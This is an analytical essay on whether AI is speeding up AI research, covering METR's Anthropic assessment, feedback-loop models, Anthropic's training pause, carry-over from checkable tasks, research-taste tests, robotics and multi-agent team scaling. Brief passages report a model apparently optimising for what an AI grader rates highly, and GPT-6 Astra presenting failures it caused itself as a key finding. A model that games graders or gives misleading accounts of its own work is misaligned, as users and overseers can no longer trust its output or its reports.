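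Revenue growth across the industry is also ambiguous evidence. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up.

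Google DeepMind's recent gains are harder to reconcile with the view that AI now drives progress. In the six months to November, its public models went from far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to level with them on many benchmarks. Yet according to Tadepalli, its results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. If AI helped with research as much as METR thinks, the company getting the most help should have pulled ahead. He concedes that Google DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, which are the ones that matter for this argument.

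A real acceleration at Anthropic best explains the test scores. The evidence that AI causes most of it is weaker, and rests mainly on METR's judgment of documents that outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's judgment deserves some weight for that reason, but the public evidence is also compatible with AI causing only half of the acceleration.

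### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may not double it again. The early forecasts depend on a feedback loop in AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that many leading researchers also expect this loop. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economics paper that models how AI may accelerate research and whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

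Economists describe research with an equation that relates the rate of discovery to what goes into it. For AI algorithms, one version is

growth rate of A = k × Lᵃ × Cᵇ × A^(−β).

A is the efficiency of the best algorithms, L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponents a and b measure how much extra labour and computing power help. With a = 0.5, quadrupling the labour doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, the next doubling of efficiency would take no more work than the last.

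Now suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more computers. Labour no longer depends on hiring, because more efficient algorithms let the same machines run more AI researchers. If labour grows in proportion to A, we can replace L with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a − β). Growth slows down if a is smaller than β and speeds up if a is greater, because each improvement then supplies enough extra labour to overcome the greater difficulty of the next.

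Small differences in β have very large effects. In this example, a is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| β = 0.5 | The same | 5 years |
| β = 0.8 | 23% longer | 15 years |

In the first row, the infinite series of doublings would end in just under four years. In practice, growth would stop earlier at some physical limit, such as the minimum computation a task needs. In the last row, AI does all the research, but progress still gets slower every year unless companies keep adding computers.

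Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself, so he thinks growth would fade. He argues that impressive gains in what AI can do bring sharply diminishing returns for research, and that keeping up the pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong.

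If Naam's measure of the loop's strength corresponds to a/β, his estimate makes that ratio 0.1 to 0.2. The equation then gives a simple answer for what the loop adds. Each gain in algorithms produces a further gain a/β times as large, which produces another, and so on. The sum of all the gains is

1 / (1 − a/β)

times the first, which is 1.11 at a ratio of 0.1 and 1.25 at 0.2. In the long run, then, automated research would make algorithms improve 11 to 25% faster than growth in computing power alone could. An economist would call that a very successful invention, but it's nothing like an explosion.

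Naam published his case six weeks before METR's assessment, arguing in part that progress showed no signs of runaway acceleration. The Anthropic data weaken that argument but don't refute his conclusion, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a large burst of progress. If uplift jumped to 9 and stayed there, with β at 0.8, algorithms would at first improve three times as fast. The pace would fall back to its old level as ideas became harder to find, and algorithms would end up about four times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. At threefold progress a year, that is a permanent lead of 15 months.

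Uplift will grow if each new model is more useful than the last. Cotra and Naam both think ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI's help will grow fast enough to outweigh this. Cotra expects it to, and writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include the details of possible bottlenecks.

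One year of faster progress is too little to estimate β, so public evidence can't show which row of the table is most accurate. The next year should be more informative. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising while its computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, Naam's estimate will be very hard to defend. If the pace settles at about twice the old rate, the result will be ambiguous, because AI's help would have to keep growing to hold it there. If the pace falls back towards the old rate even as models improve, the speedup was probably temporary.

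### Slowing down on purpose

People can also choose to slow the loop. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

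The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The company can use the six weeks to find better algorithms, and the postponed model will benefit from them. What it loses is the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction x, a 42-day postponement costs

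42x / (1 + x) days.

At x = 6%, that comes to 2.4 days. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the loss would be 14 days, so the same postponement matters much more when each model greatly speeds up research.

Amodei also announced an experiment that targets the loop more directly. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. By the same formula, the wait delays its progress by less than a day per model at x = 6% and by nearly five days at x = 50%. Stopping all research for six weeks, including small experiments, would delay Anthropic by the full six weeks, but it would delay dangerous AI by that long only if its competitors stopped too.

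## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work

Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive early depend on AI advancing quickly from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to a system that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). So far AI has advanced fastest at checkable tasks, whose results a computer can easily verify, such as code with tests and formal proofs. Managers, lawyers and historians do a great deal of work that no program can grade, so the time between SAR and TED-AI depends on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to such work.

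### Why checkable tasks advance fastest

Reinforcement learning is cheap on checkable tasks because a program can score the model's attempts. A proof checker, for example, can score a huge number of attempts overnight. But an expert has to read each attempt at planning a research project, and two experts may disagree about it.

An agent can also test its own work on such tasks, find out what is wrong and try again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt concluded in 2026 that he had badly underestimated how much this helps on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify and need few new ideas. As of 1 March, he put the 50% time horizon of public models on these tasks between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long, and he thinks well over 100 times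 is plausible. These are rough estimates from a handful of demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He thought the horizon was much shorter at a 90% success rate.

According to Greenblatt, the agent writes a set of tests and keeps improving its program against them until the budget runs out. Bad decisions do little lasting damage because the tests expose them. A program also scores METR's tasks, but he thinks it is harder for an agent to check and improve its work on them step by step.

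A simple model shows how self-checking could produce a factor of 20. Suppose an agent makes mistakes that would ruin the job at a constant rate of r per hour of work, and catches and repairs a share c of them in time. Its 50% time horizon is then

h = ln 2 / [r × (1 − c)].

With one such mistake every 20 hours and no checking, the horizon is about 14 hours. If the agent catches 95% of its mistakes, the horizon becomes 20 times as long, or 277 hours, and if it catches 99%, 100 times as long. A modest improvement in catching mistakes can therefore make the horizon much longer, which fits Greenblatt's view that progress on these tasks is already faster than exponential.

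Greenblatt's impression is that agents perform much worse on tasks that only the company can check during training than on tasks they can check themselves, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If he is right, an agent in another occupation may need a reliable way to notice its own mistakes more than millions of graded examples.

Agents can also do badly at a checkable task if it needs good ideas. Greenblatt gave his agents two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. On an AI research task, which was to improve something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. The results of that task were also easy to check, but the agents were poor at finding promising ideas and choosing between them, and they spent most of their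 time on small adjustments.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematical results the following autumn showed that AI can sometimes supply the ideas. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. That means no fast method can do it unless fast methods also exist for a vast family of problems that most experts believe have none. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in the proof was completely new. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

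These proofs are strong evidence that training on checkable tasks can produce more than patient trial and error. They are much weaker evidence about law or management, because no subject is more checkable than mathematics. People had stated both problems precisely long before the proofs were found, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. A lawyer deciding which argument to put to a jury has neither a precisely stated problem nor a comparable way to check the answer.

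Skill is uneven even among checkable subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a record 170 on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but only 164 on the software version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. If the two scales are comparable, the six-point gap between its scores represents about five months of progress at the recent rate.

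Tests can also miss much of what makes code good. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Greenblatt's agents also wrote working but poor-quality code on the large projects.

Training on automatic scores may make this worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, but if he is right, a company could keep raising its models' scores without making them better to work with.

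### Research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell strong proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored one at least two points above the other.

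Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the rerun can't show that models have got worse since August. A large improvement would probably have been visible, though. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to explain by chance.

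Readers pointed out in a forum discussion of *TASTE* that the comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. Before those conversations, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. One co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test therefore measures fairly quick judgements in a field where experts barely agree before discussion.

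Fable 5 also disagreed with the researchers more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It agreed with them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies agreement on only about 23% of the other 18. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A company could probably train this habit away, and Fable 5 would then be much closer to the researchers.

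Training on such judgements would still take a lot of expert time. Four researchers answered each question, spending about half an hour each, so the scoring took about 90 hours in total. That is nearly an hour for each usable pair. At that rate, a million pairs would take 500 people working for a year, and other experts would reject roughly a quarter of the answers.

### Office work and freelance projects

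Epoch AI's tests cover more ordinary work. The October round by Hong and colleagues gives some idea why none of the models in Hong's November study met the standard for an employee. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement or learning a style from examples. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models, a kind of mistake that running the code may not reveal.

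The leading models averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that step.

Agents are quickly improving at freelance projects that only people can judge, though they started from a very low base and still fall short of professionals on most projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, for which human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's on projects such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Better software around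 the models contributed to the gain.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, views the newest models more favourably. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He finds the remaining gaps harder to describe than before, because they are no longer simple errors. This partly fits Epoch's results, since a manager can spot a made-up fact much more easily than an experiment that measures the wrong thing.

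### Robots as a test of carry-over

Robotics offers some of the best evidence that skill does carry over. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised the model's ability to use computers and build 3D models, and people wondered whether it could also control a robot. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version of the painting was very good.

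Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground, an evaluation company, has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. On these, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. OpenAI may have trained its model Astra on robot data without saying so, which would weaken the evidence that skill carries over. Still, if understanding of space and objects transfers, we would expect a sudden gain from general-purpose models.

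Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how uneven the transfer is. The benchmarking firm gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 of its attempts at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor line. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

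In August, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that was already trained. Some of the apparent progress since then may come from how testers connect the model to the robot. The humanoid test is good evidence about whether skill carries over to an unfamiliar field. But the simulator can check all ten tasks automatically, so the test can't show whether models are getting better at work that is hard to check.

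### From SAR to TED-AI

People who expect a long wait between SAR and TED-AI argue that AI research is unusually easy to automate, because a computer can run many of the experiments and measure the results. A manager, by contrast, may need a year to find out whether hiring someone was a good decision. A company that wanted to train AI on such decisions would need records that belong to other companies or don't exist. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm side.

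Running more copies of an AI doesn't fully solve the problem of slow feedback, because the results wouldn't arrive any sooner. If mastering a skill takes five rounds of trial and correction, and the results of each round take a year to appear, a million copies will need five years, the same as one copy.

A SAR would have excellent research taste. A company can train taste in AI research partly on clear measures, such as how well the resulting model scores, even though taste seems hard to check. In the discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author replying to readers said it was uncertain whether taste learned from such measures would extend to problems that have none. The co-author added that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check test carried over easily to others. Greenblatt also thinks that taste doesn't currently carry over well from one field to another.

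If Kokotajlo is right that automated researchers would soon build AI able to learn any job from experience, the shortage of data mostly reflects how inefficiently today's models learn. People are good evidence for this. A lawyer becomes an expert after reading far less than a language model does and handling perhaps a few thousand cases, so there is already enough feedback for a sufficiently good learner. If AI learned as efficiently as people, a company could place copies in thousands of offices and combine what they learned.

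A SAR could also speed up gains in general judgement by speeding up progress in pretraining. Greenblatt suspects that outside the fields where companies train heavily, taste comes mostly from pretraining, which he thinks progresses perhaps a half to a third as fast as AI overall. If the time horizon on hard-to-check work is 20 times shorter than on checkable work, or 4.3 doublings behind, the lag is 17 months at four months per doubling and more than four years at a third of that speed. If automated researchers then made pretraining improve ten times as fast, the longer lag would shrink to about five months.

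Human learning shows that a much more efficient learner is possible, but not that a SAR would find one within a year. The tenfold speed-up is also an assumption, and it wouldn't help with skills that depend on slow feedback. The reply is most convincing for office work that produces results within days, where copies could practise quickly once employers let them in, and least convincing for long-range decisions, such as setting a company's strategy. TED-AI has to match the best people at nearly all of these kinds of work, so the slowest fields could delay it even if AI could do most office work within months of a SAR.

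Anthropic's faster pace lets forecasters test this before anyone builds a SAR. If skill carries over well, results on human-judged work such as the Remote Labor Index should improve faster along with results in code and mathematics, including in occupations for which no company has bought training data. An agent that became good at an unfamiliar job after a few weeks of doing it would be even better evidence, because Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to produce that ability.

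The case for a long wait would be stronger if AI progress on code and proofs kept accelerating while progress on work that people have to judge continued at its old rate, or occurred only where companies had paid experts for data. The strongest evidence would be an AI company whose models had done all its research for a year but which still needed people to negotiate contracts and run sales.

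## How much teams of agents gain in practice

Even if single agents stay weak at work that nobody can check quickly, a large team of them might make up the difference. That depends on whether extra agents let a team solve problems that none of its members would ever solve alone, or only finish sooner what one agent would have finished anyway.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a fixed job goes when many machines share it. If N agents can divide a share p of the job among themselves, and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish at most

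1 / [(1 − p) + p / N]

times as fast as one agent. Suppose they can divide 90% of the job. Ten agents then finish at most 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3, times as fast. No number of agents can get past 10, because the remaining tenth takes as long as it ever did.

| Share of the job that agents can divide | Speed-up with 10 agents | With 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
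| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law leaves out the time agents spend telling one another what they have done, so real teams should gain less than it predicts. It also applies only to a job of fixed size. A team looking for security flaws can use its extra members to read more code, and then the sequential part matters much less. If the team spends a tenth of its time on steps it can't divide, ten agents get through 9.1 times as much work as one agent would in the same time (0.1 + 0.9 × 10).

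Few real jobs consist of one part that divides perfectly and another that doesn't divide at all. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as webs of steps, where an agent can start a step only after the team has finished the steps it builds on. The tasks imitate the search for a better recipe for training an AI model. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step changes a recipe from the layer above, and recipes that improved on their predecessors get more variants. Chai fitted the shape of these webs to two real webs from internal experiments on AI that improves AI.

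With these settings, no team, however large, can finish such a task much more than 30 times as fast as one agent. One agent has to do all the steps itself, which takes roughly 3,000 units of time. A team can share the steps, but it must still do a chain of them through all 17 layers in order. A step takes 1 unit in the top layer and 10 in the bottom one, so the chain takes about 94 units.

Chai scores each run by the share of steps finished and by the best recipe found. The best recipe tends to be about 94% of the way down the chain. Improvements get rarer with depth, from about five in six variants beating their parent near the top to about one in three in the bottom layer. To find the best recipe, a team therefore has to work down nearly the whole chain, and extra members help by trying more branches along the way.

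Separate attempts can also help because some starting directions are better than others. In the simulation, the best recipe in a typical web scores about 0.83, but about 17% of webs contain one that scores 0.95 or more. An agent that explores one whole web therefore has about a 17% chance of finding such a recipe. If four agents each explore a different web, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. This takes the same time but four times the total work.

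### What ten times as many agents are worth

Toby Ord estimated how much real teams gain in his essay "Swarm Scaling", and Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 475*. Ord measures work in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used about half as many as the lone agent, and since the members work at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time.

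Ord found that multiplying the number of agents by ten does as much good as giving one agent 3 to 5 times the tokens. If the gain follows a power law, N agents are worth N^λ times the tokens of one, and

λ = log₁₀ 3 to log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.5 to 0.7.

The four-agent result fits the lower end, since 4^0.5 is 2. Economists find a similar pattern in human research and call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people in larger groups get in one another's way more. λ plays the same role as the exponent on labour in the equation for research progress.

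| Agents | Worth one agent with this many times the tokens | Total tokens needed to match one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3.3 times as many |
| 100 | 9 to 25 | 4 to 11 times as many |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 | 8 to 37 times as many |

The lower rows assume that λ stays the same as teams grow, which it may not. Even so, the gains are sizeable. Ord had hoped λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Ajeya Cotra's estimates of research speed already assume an exponent of about 0.5 for labour, and Ord's range supports that value or a slightly higher one.

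A large enough team can finish work by a deadline that none of its members could meet alone, which makes its speed hard to tell apart from greater ability. On Ord's figures, 10,000 agents working on a problem for four days are worth one agent using 81 to 625 times as many tokens as each of them, and that agent would need between one and seven years to use them. It would also have to keep track of its own work for all that time. The best models of late 2026 complete week-long tasks only about half the time.

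Anthropic co-founder Clark thinks the returns could rise as people learn to make agents coordinate, and cites a recent security breach as a case where agents achieved more together than the total of what each could have done alone.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A fair test gives the single agent everything the team gets. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In the simplest kind, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers. In the other three, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined these two methods. Every team had the same tools, instructions and total number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps.

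| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
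| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. An earlier version of the study covered 180 of the eventual 260 combinations of model, team and task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarised that version as showing dramatic gains on work that agents can do in parallel and losses on work done in sequence. The later version added the two programming tasks, repairing software and command-line computing, where even the best teams gained almost nothing.

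The records of the runs help explain the extremes. In Minecraft, a single agent needed three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the blocks into place and craft it. In a team, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary. Messages between the agents used up steps they needed for thinking. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, a second the company's official filings and a third the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the coordinator combined their findings.

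Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes as much effort as before. The results in the table only partly fit this estimate. Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The full statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but it explained less than half of the variation in performance. If the threshold is roughly right, better models will make teams unnecessary on more of today's tasks, and teams will be most useful on tasks that are still too hard for one agent.

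The study's most quoted result is that errors multiply 17.2-fold in teams whose members don't communicate, but only 4.4-fold under a coordinator who checks the work. These figures describe the extra work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the runs' logs. The effect on final answers was much smaller, with non-communicating teams failing on 63% of tasks, 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents. These teams also simply joined their members' answers together at the end, without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result isn't evidence against making many attempts and keeping the best.

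The teams had at most four members, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Later agents may well coordinate better. But studies that claim teams add ability should give a team and a single agent the same budget, and few do.

### What coordination costs

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law. They gave 20 small programming jobs to teams of one to five copies of a model and varied how many of the jobs depended on earlier ones. In the most divisible version, 18 jobs were independent, while in the least divisible, 16 depended on one another. In one experiment the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, and in another the agents chose their own.

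Teams gained most on the divisible version and almost nothing on the least divisible, as the law predicts. Even on the divisible version, they mostly fell short of the limit, with a median speed-up of 2.19 times. Of the three models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a shortfall too small to distinguish from chance.

Teams did much worse when agents organised themselves. Across all versions, the median speed-up was 1.36 times with assigned jobs but 0.88 times when agents chose their own, so a typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. Two agents would edit the same file at once and silently overwrite each other's changes, or one would start a job before anyone had finished the part it relied on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. The one advantage of self-organising was that a quick agent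 could take over from a slow one, which cut the median wait for the slowest member from 2.6 seconds to 1.4.

On the version of the task that was hardest to divide, teams with assigned jobs used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens to finish 1.13 times as fast. Token use could grow quickly in larger teams if every pair of agents talks, because five agents form 10 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. A coordinator avoids most of those conversations but may become a bottleneck.

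The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026) notes that the published abstract states the scaling laws more firmly than the earlier preprint did. The tests support the general pattern, but only for small teams of identical agents on programming jobs. The researchers had also fixed the dependencies in those jobs beforehand, whereas in most real projects working them out is part of the job.

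Larger teams have a similar problem. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more, and the total kept rising. Token use doesn't show whether the larger teams built better software or finished sooner.

Splitting information among agents can also make a team's decisions worse. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a classic test of group discussion that Anthropic ran on four agents. The evidence all four agents shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Teams from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, whereas a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. The agents tended to go along with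 the apparent consensus, as people do. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5, however, were right about 85% of the time. Nobody knows why, but their result shows that this weakness isn't inherent to teams.

### The case against a million agents

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments of this kind that extra agents mostly add speed. They solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam charts the measured gains alongside those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. When the chart is extended to a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger.

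The essay also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Using experiments as the measure of output gives an exponent of about 0.1, far below Ord's, but they are probably not a fair measure. Experiments need computing power of their own, which agents don't supply by writing more text, and many of the tokens were used for work other than running experiments.

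Naam and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Ord measures how many tokens a team is worth, and Naam measures how hard a problem it can solve. If each equal step in difficulty takes ten times as many tokens, Ord's exponent implies that a thousand agents get 1.4 to 2.1 steps further than one agent in the same time, and a billion agents get 4.3 to 6.3 steps further. So even a billion agents gain only a handful of steps, much as Naam says. But nobody has measured how much a step is worth, and four steps beyond today's best mathematical agents might be a great deal.

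Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that whether teams can produce new concepts is a harder question. The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, found it persuasive but wasn't sure how much it mattered while the underlying models were improving so steadily. His doubt is reasonable for forecasts of human-level AI, but the essay's argument matters more for the super-agent, since a team of much better agents may still not be far ahead of any one of them.

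Petter Holme, who studies networks, objects to the analogy with human society. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the *Science* editorial by Evans and colleagues, he accepts that people achieve more together than alone but points out that groups are also collectively stupid. Academic science, for example, produces less and less for the money it spends, so collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with the number of people. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge and now roughly balances collective stupidity. If so, adding members wouldn't get groups of people, or of agents trained on human writing, much further.

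Holme says that nobody, himself included, knows whether this is true. He adds that the people promising a breakthrough often have a stake in it, and that researchers should find out instead of arguing from what happened to human societies. Anthropic's discussion test is a good example of what he asks for, and most of its results support his view. But if analogies with people prove little, then the slowing returns of human science also prove little about agents.

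### Training agents to work together

In most of these teams, the models had been trained to work alone and a researcher designed the organisation. People would also do badly under those conditions. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong to expect that managing agents would take as much careful design as building a company. He concludes that AI can learn to organise work too.

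The best controlled evidence for this comes from *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), which trained very small models in teams of four identical agents. The agents had no assigned roles and no leader. Each worked on its own copy of the task and could send or read messages at any time. All four received the same reward, which depended on whether at least one of them got the right answer, with a small deduction for the tokens the team used.

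Jha and colleagues gave each agent in a team a single number and asked the team to list all the numbers in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams that learned by imitating successful examples. When the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own answer, teams succeeded 13% of the time, because an agent gains nothing by telling the others its number. More and more of those agents waited for their teammates to share first, and many never sent anything. With a shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on an efficient approach in which each agent made one announcement.

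This skill carried over to teams of eight, where the trained teams still succeeded more than 20 times as often as the imitators, but at sixteen agents every method struggled. This is partly because an agent in a larger team depends on more messages, and any of them can fail. If each message is received and used correctly 95% of the time, an agent in a team of four receives and correctly uses the messages from all three teammates 86% of the time (0.95³). In a team of sixteen, it does so for all fifteen teammates only 46% of the time, and in a team of a hundred almost never.

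The other task was to find the exit among 27 dead-end rooms in a branching maze. Any agent could find it alone, so the baseline for the trained teams was the same number of agents searching separately, each with the same token allowance. Teams of six beat six separate agents by about seven percentage points, and teams of four did nearly as well as six separate agents. Agents that couldn't message each other tended to take the first door listed, and often failed if the exit was behind the third. Agents that could message each other claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished, which nearly halved the repeated work.

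The agents learned to cooperate, but the gain was modest, and at the largest team sizes agents searching separately also came close to perfect success. The teams were compared with several short searches rather than one long one, so a single agent with six times the allowance might have explored the maze just as well, only more slowly. Jha and colleagues used two simple tasks and trained each kind of team once, so the results could be better or worse with much larger models.

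Better organisation can also make teams cheaper. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) reports that the makers of the coding tool Cursor had an older and a newer swarm each build the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer swarm coordinated better and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This shows that the overhead Mieczkowski and colleagues measured can be reduced. Because both teams were swarms, it doesn't show that a swarm beats one agent.

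### The tasks on which a super-agent is plausible

Teams are most promising on problems where agents can search in many directions and it is easy to check which of them succeeded. The check replaces most of the coordination, because nobody has to read the failed attempts. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents to prove a long-standing theorem about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. No one has shown that one agent with the same total budget would have failed, but it would have needed far longer.

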